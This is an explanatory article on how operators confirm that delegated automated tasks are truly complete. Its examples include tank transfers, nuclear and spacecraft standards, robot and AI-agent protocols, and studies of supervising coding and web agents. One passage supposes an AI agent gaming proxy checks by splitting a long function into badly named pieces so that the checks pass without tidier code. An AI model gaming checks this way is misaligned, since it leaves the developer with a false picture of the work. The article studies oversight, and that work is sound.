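# Feedback on Delegated Automated Tasks and How an Operator Knows They Are Complete

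## Delegating a task and supervising it

A delegated automated task is work that a person gives to a machine as a goal or an instruction, leaving the detailed actions to the machine. Pilots delegate when they set an autopilot to hold an altitude, plant staff when they start the automatic sequence that brings a reactor to power, and software developers when they ask an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself) to fix a bug in their code. The operator is the person who delegates the task and stays responsible for the result. Because operators do not perform the actions themselves, they depend on feedback (the machine's lights, displays, messages and reports) to find out how the work went. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement since the 1960s, mostly under the name supervisory control.

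A washing machine illustrates the main terms. An operator loads it, chooses a 40-degree programme, presses start and leaves the room. The lamp that comes on is an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the machine has received the instruction. When the programme ends, the machine beeps. The beep is a completion signal, the general name for any light, message or status code that announces the end of a task. The goal condition is the state the operator wanted, in this case clean clothes. An ordinary machine beeps whenever the programme reaches its last step, even if the operator forgot the detergent. If the clothes are still dirty, the beep is a false completion, meaning a completion signal without the goal condition. Checking a shirt collar provides outcome evidence, which is information about the clothes themselves rather than the steps the machine completed.

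### Supervisory control

The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes work with automated systems in the same way. The operator gives directives to a computer, which acts on the process through its own sensors and motors and returns condensed information to the operator. The report applies the idea to aircraft, ships, chemical plants, power stations and robots.

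The system has to condense its feedback because one operator may oversee many low-level controllers at once. Sheridan and Hennessy also assume that nobody can follow every event in a complex system, or weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available. Ideally, they write, the system would give the operator all the information a particular decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, and would draw attention to conditions such as failures. The designer has to decide in advance what to include in that summary, and the operator's understanding of the task is based on that selection.

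A computer can carry out an instruction in a closed loop or an open loop. In a closed loop, it measures the effect of its actions and corrects them, as a washing machine does when it heats the water until a thermometer reads 40 degrees. In an open loop, it acts without measuring the effect, as the same machine does when it rinses for twelve minutes whether or not any soap is left. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator may be unable to tell which is happening, because he or she sees everything through the computer. A "finished" signal after a closed loop is based on a measurement, though perhaps not of the thing the operator cares about, while after an open loop it means only that the steps ran.

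### Sheridan's five roles

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five roles that repeat in order: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Each role needs a different kind of feedback, at a different speed.

When planning a task, the operator decides what the machine should achieve, within what limits, and when it should stop. The relevant feedback at this stage comes from earlier runs. Planning also sets the standard for judging later feedback, and without that standard the operator has no way to check a completion signal. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software developer in the study usually included the situation, the success criteria and the cautions in a plan for an AI coding agent.

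**Teach.** The operator turns the plan into instructions that the machine can execute. Sheridan and Hennessy call this role instructing, and they include in it telling the machine to stop an action once it is complete or has become abnormal. The operator therefore sets the rule that later triggers the completion signal at this stage. The operator needs an acknowledgement, and preferably a display of the chosen setting, to notice a 90-degree programme before putting the wool in. Park and colleagues found that with coding agents, planning covers most of the initial teaching, because the agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. However, one developer explained that a plan cannot hold all of a person's intent, so the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only in the finished work.

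**Monitor.** The operator watches the automatic operation to check that it is satisfactory and makes small adjustments. Feedback circulates fastest in this role. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the work as supervising a talented assistant, and notes that the operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether the assistant needs help. The operator often has little to base that estimate on beyond the incoming signals and a knowledge of how the system normally behaves.

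**Intervene.** The operator interrupts the automatic control to switch tasks, deal with an emergency, or make a repair. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to reverse the closing doors. That operator can see the passenger and the doors directly, but someone in a control room has to infer from instruments that intervention is needed, and then needs more feedback to find out whether it worked.

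The operator **learns** from the experience in order to plan better next time. This is the slowest loop, and false completions can do lasting damage here because a person who never discovers that the clothes came out dirty will choose the same programme again.

The relative importance of the five roles changes as machines take on longer tasks. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the more automated a process is, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. In their example, an AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, and an employer who approved every reply would save hardly any time. People are also poor at monitoring over long periods because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Supervision therefore moves to planning and teaching before the task and learning after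 it.

That argument is philosophical, but the developers Park and colleagues studied behave much as it predicts. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them diagram how they supervised the agents. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, when they left the agent running and planned another task or watched videos. They also treated reviewing finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had included it in monitoring. The researchers then coded 30 Reddit threads and found 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. The gap is wide, but the counts show what developers write about, not necessarily how they spend their time, and the researchers had selected threads rich in talk of supervision.

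When an operator waits instead of watching, the completion signal is also their cue to stop waiting and return. A coding agent usually sends this signal with a work report, the agent's own written account of what it did.

### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automation by how far a machine goes before a person has to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses five levels in NUREG-0700, its 2020 guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous operation. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) had adapted the scale for nuclear plants in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, drawing on the work of the aviation researcher Charles Billings. Operation by consent and operation by exception matter most for feedback.

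Under operation by consent, the automation acts when the operator directs it to, and the operator watches closely and approves its actions. Under operation by exception, the automation runs essentially by itself unless it meets specified circumstances, and the operator approves only critical decisions. The NRC gives the example of reactor start-up, which some new designs divide into several sequences. Under operation by consent, the operator authorises the first sequence, the automation performs it and stops at a hold point, and the operator verifies the result before authorising the next. Under operation by exception, the automation completes a sequence, verifies its own performance and moves on to the next. It stops and notifies the operator only if something unexpected happens.

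Under management by consent, the operator needs evidence of the outcome at every hold point, in enough detail to support a decision, and the pause gives them time to examine it. If the display offers only a completion message and a "continue" button, the approval is a formality. Under management by exception, the operator needs much less routine detail but depends on alerts arriving when they should. The system now checks its own work, so the operator can take a long silence as good news only if the automatic checks cover the right things and the alerting channel works.

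*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), sets out a finer scale of ten levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human. At level 7 it informs the human, at level 8 it does so only if the human asks, at level 9 only if it "decides to do so", and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The same action, carried out equally well, can therefore be at level 7 or level 9 depending on whether the human is told about it.

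Some systems also change their level of automation during operation. The operator may order the change, or a measured value such as workload may trigger it. The NRC notes that an automatic change saves the operator effort but may go unnoticed. An operator who believes the system still needs consent to proceed may then wait for an approval request that never comes, while the next sequence is already under way.

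### What delegation removes

A person who washes a shirt by hand feels the grease loosen and sees the water run clear. Doing the task and checking it are nearly the same activity, so the person needs no separate signal that it is finished. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt describe manual control as a loop in which what people perceive guides what they do, and what they do guides what they look at next. Supervision breaks this loop, and the operator sees only what the designer chose to send back. Lee and Seppelt connect this loss with a weaker grasp of how the system behaves and less readiness to take over.

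Automation sometimes removes a source of feedback entirely. A driver normally keeps to the lane by watching the road and feeling the forces on the steering wheel, and automatic lane keeping may remove those forces while leaving the road in view. Paper mill operators lost more feedback when automation moved them from the plant floor into control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on. These cues had never been listed as instruments, so no one was required to replace them.

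Automation can also replace raw information with a processed summary. Lee and Seppelt acknowledge that integrated displays can be easy to understand in routine conditions, but they illustrate the danger with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which lost its satellite position signal and began estimating its position from speed and heading. For over 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed them on their intended course, and they learned of the error when the ship ran aground. The NRC gives another example, in which an automatic controller keeps the water in a leaking tank at a set level. As long as the controller can pump in enough water, the level stays correct and the operators may not know that anything is wrong. Someone filling the tank by hand would notice how much water it was taking.

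Operators who cannot cope with the detail of raw data need a summary, so raw data alone would not solve the problem. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest offering both a condensed view for ordinary use and a view that gives more direct access to the details of the task. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman went further and blamed many failures of automation on poor feedback rather than on automation itself.

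### Three questions that feedback must answer

An operator who cannot see the work directly needs to know whether the task is still running, whether it has reached its goal, and whether the next task may begin.

An operator cannot tell from an "on" light whether a task is progressing slowly or has stalled. A silent washing machine, for example, may be soaking the clothes or may have stopped because of a blocked drain. AI agents stall too, and one developer quoted by Park and colleagues had set up monitors to catch agents that got "hung or stuck in place". The NRC recommends showing whether a task is still running and making progress by displaying its progress against the goal, for example as a graph of the changing value with the target marked.

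A machine can stop for many reasons, so stopping doesn't show that the task has reached its goal. The NRC wants displays to show clearly when a goal has been reached, and automated systems to confirm that the actions following from an operator's input are complete. These are different pieces of information, because a pump can complete its action by running for its full ten minutes and still leave the tank half empty.

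Even when one task has finished, the next may have to wait for something else. Clean clothes cannot go into the dryer if it is still full of towels. Engineers call a condition that must be true before a step may start a permissive. An empty dryer is one, and so is the closed door that a washing machine requires before it will fill. The NRC asks for a display of these conditions so that operators can tell when they may start the automation and why it has not started when expected.

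## What it means for a task to be complete

When an operator asks whether a task has reached its goal, the answer "done" can mean several things, each of which can be true while the next is false. It can mean that the machine has received the instruction, accepted it, started on it or carried out every action. It can also mean that the actions had their intended effect, that the goal condition now holds, or that it still holds when somebody needs it.

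### One transfer, seven stages

Suppose tank A holds 100 cubic metres of liquid and tank B holds 10. An operator tells an automatic controller to transfer 40 cubic metres from A to B. The controller has to open two valves, run a pump that moves 20 cubic metres an hour, stop it after two hours and close the valves. The goal condition is that tank B holds 50 cubic metres.

The controller has *received* the instruction once a readable copy arrives. It has not yet checked whether the transfer is possible, and it should refuse if tank B has room for only another 30 cubic metres. Once the instruction passes such checks, the controller has *accepted* it, but the transfer may have to wait an hour because another job is using the pump. The task has *started* when the valves open and the pump begins to turn, but the pump may overheat and shut down ten minutes later.

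If nothing interrupts the sequence, the controller has *carried out its actions* after two hours. But if someone has left a hand-operated valve shut further along the pipe, the pump has run without moving any liquid into tank B. An open-loop controller cannot detect this. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced a similar problem in 1979, when a light showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position.

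Now suppose the hand valve is open but the pump is worn and moves only 18 cubic metres an hour. The transfer has its *intended effect*, since liquid moves from tank A to tank B. But the *goal condition* does not hold, because tank B ends up with 46 cubic metres instead of the required 50. Even if tank B does reach 50, the condition may not *still hold* when it matters. If a drain valve leaks half a cubic metre an hour, tank B will be down to 46 when the next shift uses it eight hours later.

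### A definition of completion

A delegated task is complete when its goal condition holds and the automation has finished acting on it. A task that has merely ended meets only the second requirement. Meeting only the first is not enough either. If someone sets the pump's timer to three hours by mistake, the level in tank B passes 50 cubic metres after two hours and carries on to 70. The goal condition holds for a moment as the level passes 50, but nobody would call the task complete then, because the pump is still running.

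The definition depends on how well the operator has stated the goal condition, and "transfer 40 cubic metres" is incomplete. No gauge is exact, so the operator needs to specify a tolerance. The liquid also has to be there by a certain time and stay long enough to be useful. A fuller condition is that tank B holds between 49.5 and 50.5 cubic metres from 14:00 until the next shift draws on it at 22:00. Under this condition, the leaking drain valve counts as a failure of the task rather than a separate problem.

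The operator also has to choose between describing a change and describing a state. Suppose the connection drops just after the operator sends the instruction, and the operator, unsure whether it got through, sends it again. Repeating an instruction to transfer 40 cubic metres leaves tank B with 90 cubic metres instead of 50, but repeating an instruction to bring tank B to 50 cubic metres does no harm, because no further transfer is needed.

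Spacecraft engineers have the same problem over a worse connection. ECSS, a cooperation between the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry, writes common standards for European space projects. Its standard on operating spacecraft (ECSS, 2025) rules out "flip/flop" commands, which turn a device on if it is off and off if it is on. It also requires a positive acknowledgement for any command whose effect already existed before the command ran. In that case the spacecraft has done nothing, but it is in the state the operator wanted. Likewise, under the definition above, the task of bringing tank B to 50 cubic metres is complete if a colleague has already filled it to that level by hand.

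### How engineered systems report the stages

Engineers have divided tasks into reportable stages in several current specifications, four of which cover spacecraft, robots and AI agents.

ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016) covers the messages between a spacecraft and the ground. ECSS still listed the 2016 issue among its *Space engineering* standards in 2026. ROS 2 is a software framework for robots. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) set out the design of its "actions", which one program uses to give another a job that takes some time. Agent2Agent is a protocol through which one AI agent delegates work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to tools such as databases, and its *Tasks* extension handles tool calls that are too slow to wait for.

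| Stage | Spacecraft command | ROS 2 action | Agent2Agent task | Model Context Protocol task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Report only if routing fails | No separate state | Submitted | No separate state |
| Accepted | Acceptance report | Accepted | No separate state | Reply with a task ID |
| Started | Start report | Executing | Working | Working |
| Actions under way | Progress reports on steps | Feedback messages | Status updates | Working, with an optional message |
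| Ended, reported as a success | Successful completion report | Succeeded | Completed | Completed |
| Ended in another way | Failed completion report | Aborted or canceled | Failed, canceled or rejected | Failed or cancelled |
| Effect produced, goal condition met | Telemetry, under a separate standard | Whatever the developer puts in the result | Whatever the agent returns | Whatever the tool returns |
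| Goal condition still holding | Telemetry | None | None | None |

All four distinguish a task in progress from one that has ended. They differ more in how they define success and in who checks for it.

The software that executes a spacecraft command checks certain preconditions and reports the start, then checks the conditions for each step and reports progress. At the end, it checks any post-conditions and reports successful completion if they hold and no step has failed. The designers declare these conditions in advance for every type of command. For the tank transfer, they could choose "the pump has stopped" or "tank B has gained 40 cubic metres", and the operator would receive the same report either way. ECSS explains in a note that the report means only that the software has checked the declared post-conditions, and "does not necessarily mean that the request execution is successful".

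A report of "completed" can mean that the procedure ended or that the goal was met, depending on which test the designers chose for the software to apply. In its operability standard, ECSS also requires that people on the ground can observe a command's effect in telemetry, the stream of measurements and status values that the spacecraft sends down. An operator can then compare the report with the state of the equipment.

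The ECSS operability standard also separates a command from any longer process it starts. It sets a maximum duration for each command so that the ground knows when it can send the next one. A command may still start an automatic process with its own goal, as long as the ground can monitor that process. In the tank example, the command to begin the transfer could be complete within a second, with two hours of pumping still to come.

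In a ROS 2 action, the program that wants a job done sends a goal, receives feedback during the work, and gets a result when execution ends, whether or not the job succeeded. Khalifa University's *Lecture 19* lists three states for a goal in progress (accepted, executing and canceling) and three final ones (succeeded, aborted and canceled). The word "succeeded" refers to the goal rather than the procedure, and the ROS Wiki, which documents the first version of ROS, defines it as the goal having been achieved. In practice, the developer of the program that performs the action writes the code that chooses between "succeeded" and "aborted", and that code may or may not measure anything.

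Biggs and colleagues illustrate the format with a dishwashing robot. The goal is to wash all the dishes, the feedback gives a percentage and the number cleaned so far, and the result is the total number cleaned. A total of twelve is a success if there were twelve dishes and a failure if there were twenty, so the client cannot judge the outcome from the total alone. The client also cannot tell whether "cleaned" means that the robot inspected each dish or only that the dish went through the wash.

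In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, the agent doing a task decides whether to mark it completed or failed. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page defines a completed task as one that "has finished successfully" and a failed task as one that finished with an error. The client can see the task's states and output but not the agent's tools, memory or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Ghumare's sample program calls the agent, attaches whatever comes back as the result, and sets the task to "completed" with the text "Done!", without testing the result. The sample is a demonstration, and a careful developer would add a test, but the protocol does not require one.

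By default, the call that sends a message to an agent returns when the task reaches a final state or pauses to wait for something, such as more information or a login. Ghumare counts two such interrupted states among the protocol's nine. A client program that assumes the task is over when the call returns, without checking the state, would treat a question from the agent as a completed task.

The meaning of "completed" for Model Context Protocol tasks has changed within a year. Suppose an AI agent calls a tool to make the tank transfer, and the tool returns a message, flagged as an error, that the pump shut down after 12 cubic metres. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), that task should end as "failed". Under the July 2026 version, it ends as "completed" because the tool returned a result. "Failed" now covers only errors in the exchange of messages itself.

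Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, describes the change as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. There is a good case for it, because the status now shows only whether the request produced a result, and the client reads the result to find out what happened in the tanks. But the Model Context Protocol definition still describes a completed task as one that "completed successfully", which can suggest that the task did what the operator wanted. Anyone who checks only the status will record 40 cubic metres for a transfer that stopped at 12. In this protocol, "completed" means that the procedure ended, and the server that runs the tool decides when that has happened.

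A Model Context Protocol task has no state for waiting in a queue, so a transfer waiting for the pump may look the same as one in progress unless the server adds a message. ROS 2 has separate states for the two, which makes it easier to tell a slow job from one that has not begun.

### Hard cases

By the definition above, a task such as keeping tank B at 50 cubic metres is never complete, which seems right because the automation never finishes acting. The operator instead needs to know whether the condition has held so far. ECSS handles the equivalent case of a spacecraft's operating modes with a single report when the mode changes and regular telemetry that identifies the current mode, which shows whether it has continued. For the tank, a lone "completed" message would be misleading, because it could only refer to switching the controller on. If the operator adds an end time, such as Friday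 at 18:00, the task can be complete in the ordinary sense.

If the pump fails and the controller abandons the transfer, the task has ended without being complete. In ROS 2, this status is called "aborted". In a draft revision of its packet standard, ECSS (2024) states explicitly that a command aborted during execution produces a report of failed completion. The operator should not assume that a failed transfer changed nothing. The valves may still be open, and Tank B may have gained 12 cubic metres, in which case a second transfer of the full 40 would leave too much in the tank.

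Cancellation causes a similar problem. Under the 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol, a cancelled task keeps the status "cancelled" even if the work finishes. In the later version, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still finish as "completed". An operator who cancels a transfer can therefore find all 40 cubic metres in tank B. If the status is "cancelled", this is the reverse of a false completion, since the goal condition holds but the task is not marked as complete.

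A partly completed task may be useful or useless, depending on what the result is for. Suppose 30 of 40 cubic metres have been transferred to tank B. If the tank stores fuel, the operator already has most of the benefit. If it holds one ingredient of a chemical batch that needs the exact amount, the operator has nothing usable yet. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the operator cannot judge by a progress figure alone and has to decide beforehand whether a partial result is worth having.

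Under ECSS, designers must choose whether a command that contains several instructions can start when some of them are unsuitable. When a command loads data into several areas of memory, the software refuses to start unless every instruction is suitable. A command that switches on several monitoring functions can start even if some instructions are unsuitable, because they are independent of one another. The rule for the final report is stricter, and the whole command is reported as a failed completion if even one step fails. This protects the operator from a false "success", but one failure in ten steps produces the same type of report as ten failures in ten, so the operator needs the details to tell them apart.

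A task's result may not last after the task is reported complete. The leak in tank B makes the goal condition false some hours after an accurate signal, but the signal does not change, because designers make final states permanent. In Agent2Agent, a task cannot restart once it reaches a final state. The A2A Project's *life of a task* page explains that this lets clients refer back to a task and its output without worrying that either has changed. The Model Context Protocol had the same rule in 2025. Permanence is sensible for a record, but it means that "completed" describes the moment when someone or something set the status. An operator who reads it at 22:00 sees the status the controller set at 14:00. How useful that is depends on the task, since a file copied to a disk will probably still be there in the evening and a heated tank will have cooled.

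A vague goal such as "tidy up this code" has no goal condition that a machine could test. A developer can replace it with proxy signals that are easy to check, such as whether every test still passes, no function is longer than fifty lines, and no variable is unused. These checks are good for catching failures, but passing them all is weak evidence of success, because an agent could do so by chopping one long function into ten badly named pieces, which wouldn't help the developer who asked for tidier code.

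When a task is vague, "completed" can reasonably mean only that the work is ready for review, and the task is complete when the operator is satisfied. An Agent2Agent task can pause to ask what the operator means by "tidy". If the operator dislikes the result and requests changes, the A2A Project treats the request as a new task linked to the original, which still counts as finished. A history of five completed tasks may therefore record one piece of work that took five attempts. The developer whom Park and colleagues found writing success criteria into the agent's plan was trying to settle in advance some of what would count as complete.

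A task can reach its goal and still have unwanted side effects. Suppose tank B holds its 50 cubic metres, but the controller opened a shared valve in the process and contaminated tank C. The task is complete under the goal condition as the operator worded it. Most operators would object, because they also wanted everything else left alone but did not think to mention it. The remedy is for the goal condition to state what must stay the same as well as what must change. For spacecraft, ECSS does this with a general rule that reconfiguring one unit must not affect the status or operation of any unrelated unit.

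A rule of that kind works well on a spacecraft, where engineers have a list of every unit and telemetry for most of them. It is harder to apply to an AI agent working in a large codebase, or to a plant with pipes that nobody has mapped for twenty years. The operator cannot list everything that should stay the same, and a test for the stated goal will not find damage elsewhere. A completion signal can then be correct about tank B while the operator does not know that tank C is contaminated.

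## What the operator needs to see

To confirm that a task has reached its goal, an operator needs six things: the goal as the system understood it, the current status, progress against the plan, any obstacles, the conditions that end the task, and evidence of the outcome. In 2010, O'Hara and colleagues drew up a similar list for nuclear control rooms, covering the automation's goals, status, progress, processes, difficulties and division of responsibilities. Their list is meant to keep operators aware of what the automation is doing while it works. For an operator who comes back two hours later, the processes matter less, and the ending conditions and outcome evidence matter more.

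### Goal, status and progress

A display should show the goal in the form the system is using. Suppose tank B holds 10 cubic metres and the operator of the tank controller types "40", meaning "add 40 cubic metres". The controller interprets this as "fill tank B to 40", pumps 30 cubic metres, stops and reports success. Unless the display has a line such as "target for tank B: 40", the operator may confirm a task they didn't request. Every later figure will look right, because the controller compares it with the wrong target. The NRC gives the example of a display showing the band in which the automation should hold a steam generator's water level. Operators who know the band can spot a level outside it.

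Instructions in ordinary language leave more room for this error. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which combines Reddit reports of failed delegation with a scenario-based study of users, recommends interfaces that let users examine an agent's interpretation of the task and that flag departures from what they expected. Interfaces increasingly show raw action traces and lists of changed files, from which users have to work out the interpretation themselves.

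Status means whether the task is waiting, running, paused or over. An operator who can't see it may walk away from a task that never started, or start a second transfer on top of the first. The NRC asks for an alarm when automation that should start by itself fails to, such as when a feedwater pump is still idle a set time after receiving its signal. It also asks that operators be notified of other important changes, with more urgent changes shown more prominently and those that can wait given only an unobtrusive message. The display should also show cautions about using the automation in the current situation. If tank B's level gauge is out for repair, for example, the operator should learn before the transfer that the display can't confirm the result.

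When a person and a machine share a task, the status display has to cover both. The NRC's examples of what to display are a need for operator input, the subtasks completed, and a need for one side to wait until the other has finished. If someone has to open a hand valve before the controller can start the pump, and the display doesn't show this, the operator and the controller may each wait for the other.

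A progress figure is useful only beside an expected value. If the display shows "Tank B: 27 cubic metres" after an hour of pumping, the operator can't tell that the transfer is behind unless the display also shows that the figure should be 30. The figure also needs to be measured, because a progress bar driven by a timer reaches 50% halfway through the planned time even if no liquid has moved. Without both a measured value and a planned one, the operator discovers a shortfall only at the end, too late to stop the transfer and look for the cause.

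### Obstacles and ending conditions

The NRC wants automation to contact the operator when it meets an obstacle to its goal or needs data that it cannot get from its instruments. The automation should also warn the operator of conditions outside the range in which it works reliably. For instance, a controller may perform well only while its input measurements stay within certain limits.

An obstacle that the automation worked around can matter as much as one that stopped it. If the usual valve sticks and the controller uses a shared line instead, the transfer finishes normally and the operator has no reason to check tank C for contamination. The designer has to decide in advance whether the automation should report a successful workaround.

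If the obstacle does stop the automation, the operator needs to see more than the word "stopped". For operation by exception, the NRC asks that the display identify the exception and give the operator the information needed to evaluate it, since the right response depends on the cause. An operator might restart a pump that stopped because of a brief power cut, but not one that overheated.

The NRC also asks for information about the conditions for terminating automation, so that operators know when they no longer need it. Operators can also use these conditions to tell whether "complete" is based on a timer or on a reading from tank B. An operator who cannot see the conditions may well assume there is a reading when there is only a timer.

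The NRC warns about "underspecification" in its chapter on computer-based procedures, which guide operators through a series of steps and can check some of them automatically. Underspecification happens when the computer's test for a step leaves out things an operator would consider. For example, the test for a transfer is underspecified if it only checks that the pump is off and the valves are shut, because an operator would also look at the tanks.

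### Outcome evidence

The NRC wants clear feedback when the system receives an instruction, when it completes its actions, and when it attains its goal. This wording does not specify which measurement should show that the goal has been attained, so a designer could comply by using a green light that comes on when a timer runs out.

The chapter on computer-based procedures recommends that designers show where the system gets each value and let operators verify its assessment of the plant, including its measurements and step logic. Either the computer or the operator can mark a step complete, depending on whether the computer has the criteria and information to decide. A tank controller with no reading from tank B should therefore leave the "tank B at 50" box empty for the operator to tick after checking a gauge.

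Operators should also be able to ask the automation for the basis of its actions and recommendations. The NRC wants it to answer at least "what" questions, such as what event led to the present state and what its consequences are. If an operator asks why the transfer counts as complete, the controller might list the elapsed time, the stopped pump and the shut valves. The operator can then see that the list contains no measurement from tank B, but operators are likely to ask only if they already have some doubt.

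For operation by consent, where the operator has to authorise the next step, the NRC asks for the status of every task assigned to the automation, done or still to come. It also asks for the information operators need to evaluate the current tasks easily and decide whether all the conditions for continuing hold. A column of ticks shows only the status. Suppose the next step is to heat tank B, and the heater is safe only when at least 48 cubic metres of liquid cover it. A tick beside "transfer" would suggest that heating can start even if the tank held only 44 cubic metres, so the operator also needs to see the level.

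### The missing six cubic metres

The display below shows the tank transfer before it starts, as it should end, and as it has ended. Volumes are in cubic metres.

| Reading | Before | Expected at end | Actual at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ready | Complete | Complete |
| Pump | Off | Off | Off |
| Valves | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| Tank A | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Tank B | 10 | 50 | 44 |
| Both tanks together | 110 | 110 | 104 |

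The first four readings are exactly as expected. Tank A's level is a real measurement, but it shows only that 40 cubic metres left. The level in tank B reveals that the task has missed its goal, because the tank holds 44 cubic metres instead of 50. Comparing the two tanks reveals something more:

missing volume = loss from tank A − gain in tank B = 40 − 34 = 6 cubic metres

Engineers call this comparison a mass balance. Strictly, it should compare masses, since liquids shrink as they cool, but even a 20-degree drop would usually account for less than one cubic metre out of 40.

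The "sequence complete" message cannot show that 6 cubic metres are missing because the controller bases the message on the timer, the pump and the valves. These end in the same state whether tank B gains 40 cubic metres, 34 or none, so a brighter light or a more reliable message would not help. If the designer also required tank B to read between 49.5 and 50.5, the controller would report that the sequence had ended short of its target. That check would catch this failure but not every loss of liquid, as a comparison of four possible transfers shows.

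| What happened | Tank A lost | Tank B gained | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound transfer | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Worn pump, stopped by timer | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Leaking pipe, pump stopped by timer | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Same leak, pump stopped when tank B reads 50 | about 47 | 40 | about 7 |

In all four cases the pump ends up off, the valves are shut and the original message reads "sequence complete". With the worn pump, tank B is short but no liquid has escaped, so the operator can safely pump the remaining 4 cubic metres. With the leak and the timer, pumping more would also spill more. In the last case the goal condition holds and tank B looks correct, because the controller compensated for the leak by drawing extra liquid from tank A. Only the balance shows that 7 cubic metres went elsewhere.

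The balance depends on how accurate the gauges are. If each reading is accurate to within 0.5 cubic metres, the four readings in the calculation could together be wrong by 2 at most, so a gap of 6 is real. If each could be wrong by 2, the total error could reach 8 and there might be no loss. A useful display would therefore show the missing volume beside the largest gap that gauge error could explain.

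The operator still has to find out where the liquid went. It may have leaked out or flowed into tank C through an open branch. It may also be harmlessly in the pipe, which may have been empty at the start and, at 20 centimetres wide and 190 metres long, holds about 6 cubic metres. Watching the level in tank B with the valves shut would help narrow this down, because if it keeps falling, the tank itself is leaking.

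A running balance would have given an earlier warning. If the pump moves 20 cubic metres an hour and the pipe leaks steadily, the gap grows by 3 cubic metres an hour. With gauges accurate to within 0.5 cubic metres, measurement error could cause a gap of up to 2 cubic metres. The leak would exceed that after 40 minutes, and an operator who stopped the pump then would lose about 2 cubic metres instead of 6.

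### Tasks that produce files or answers

The same kind of balance works for some software tasks. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has moved 400 files from one folder to another. The first folder has 400 fewer files, but the second has only 394 more, perhaps because six files overwrote others with the same names. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, calls this indirect monitoring, which means inferring progress from effects on a shared environment, such as changes to a file system. It treats events an agent publishes itself, such as "task completed", as a separate source of information.

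Other tasks leave a result that the operator can inspect directly. One task in the user study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online shopping cart. Participants could review the agent's plan and watch its browser, but the cart showed whether the agent had added the right pizza. The researchers also checked the results by hand to decide whether each task had met its goal.

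An answer is harder to check, because the evidence lies in how the agent found it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a particular website. The agent returns an address. To confirm it, the user needs to know that the agent searched the right city, applied the student filter and sorted by price. A link to the website may open a page without those settings, so the user would have to repeat the search.

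A full log contains this information but makes it hard to find. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents and labelled each step by whether someone would need it to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, but only 3 were needed for verification. The rest included page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Newer agents may waste fewer steps than the 2025 models used in these runs, but their full logs will still include much that is irrelevant to the answer.

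HANSEL, the researchers' own tool, picks out the pages that support the answer and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place. A user can then see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city and correct it on the page. The tool found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labelled as evidence. In a study with 14 participants, it reduced the time and perceived effort of the tasks that people completed correctly, but this doesn't establish that they caught more errors.

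### The FAA's guidelines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers similar ground in a design standard for its own systems, including air traffic control. In the 2003 edition, the FAA sets a minimum: automation should keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and report any failure or degradation. Four guidelines deal with feedback in particular:

- Users should be able to visualise the consequences of a decision, whether they or the system made it.
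- Responses to commands should be brief and unambiguous.
- Users should remain continually aware of each automated system's function or malfunction, and of the results.
- Automation should give effective feedback on its actions and their purpose.

The FAA describes automation with poor feedback as "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users.

The FAA includes results and output in its feedback guidelines, which comes closer to asking for evidence of the outcome than the NRC's request for confirmation that actions are complete. The NRC gives designers more guidance, though, because the FAA's four feedback guidelines don't cover obstacles or ending conditions. The FAA also asks for responses that are brief and unambiguous, but the tank example shows that these aims can conflict. "Complete" is brief, but it is ambiguous unless the operator knows what the controller tested.

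All four feedback guidelines in the standard use "should", which usually marks a recommendation. The FAA uses "shall", which usually marks a binding requirement, when it tells designers to make automation failures unambiguously obvious. In the leaking transfer, the timer, pump, valves and controller all worked as designed, so a designer could argue that the automation had not failed and that the binding rule did not apply to the missing 6 cubic metres.

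The FAA also recommends that users "independently" monitor critical functions, meaning that they watch them separately from other tasks. A user who does this can respond within about a second, while one who is busy with another task may take several seconds. This differs from an independent check because an operator could give tank B's display undivided attention and still be relying on the same gauge as the controller.

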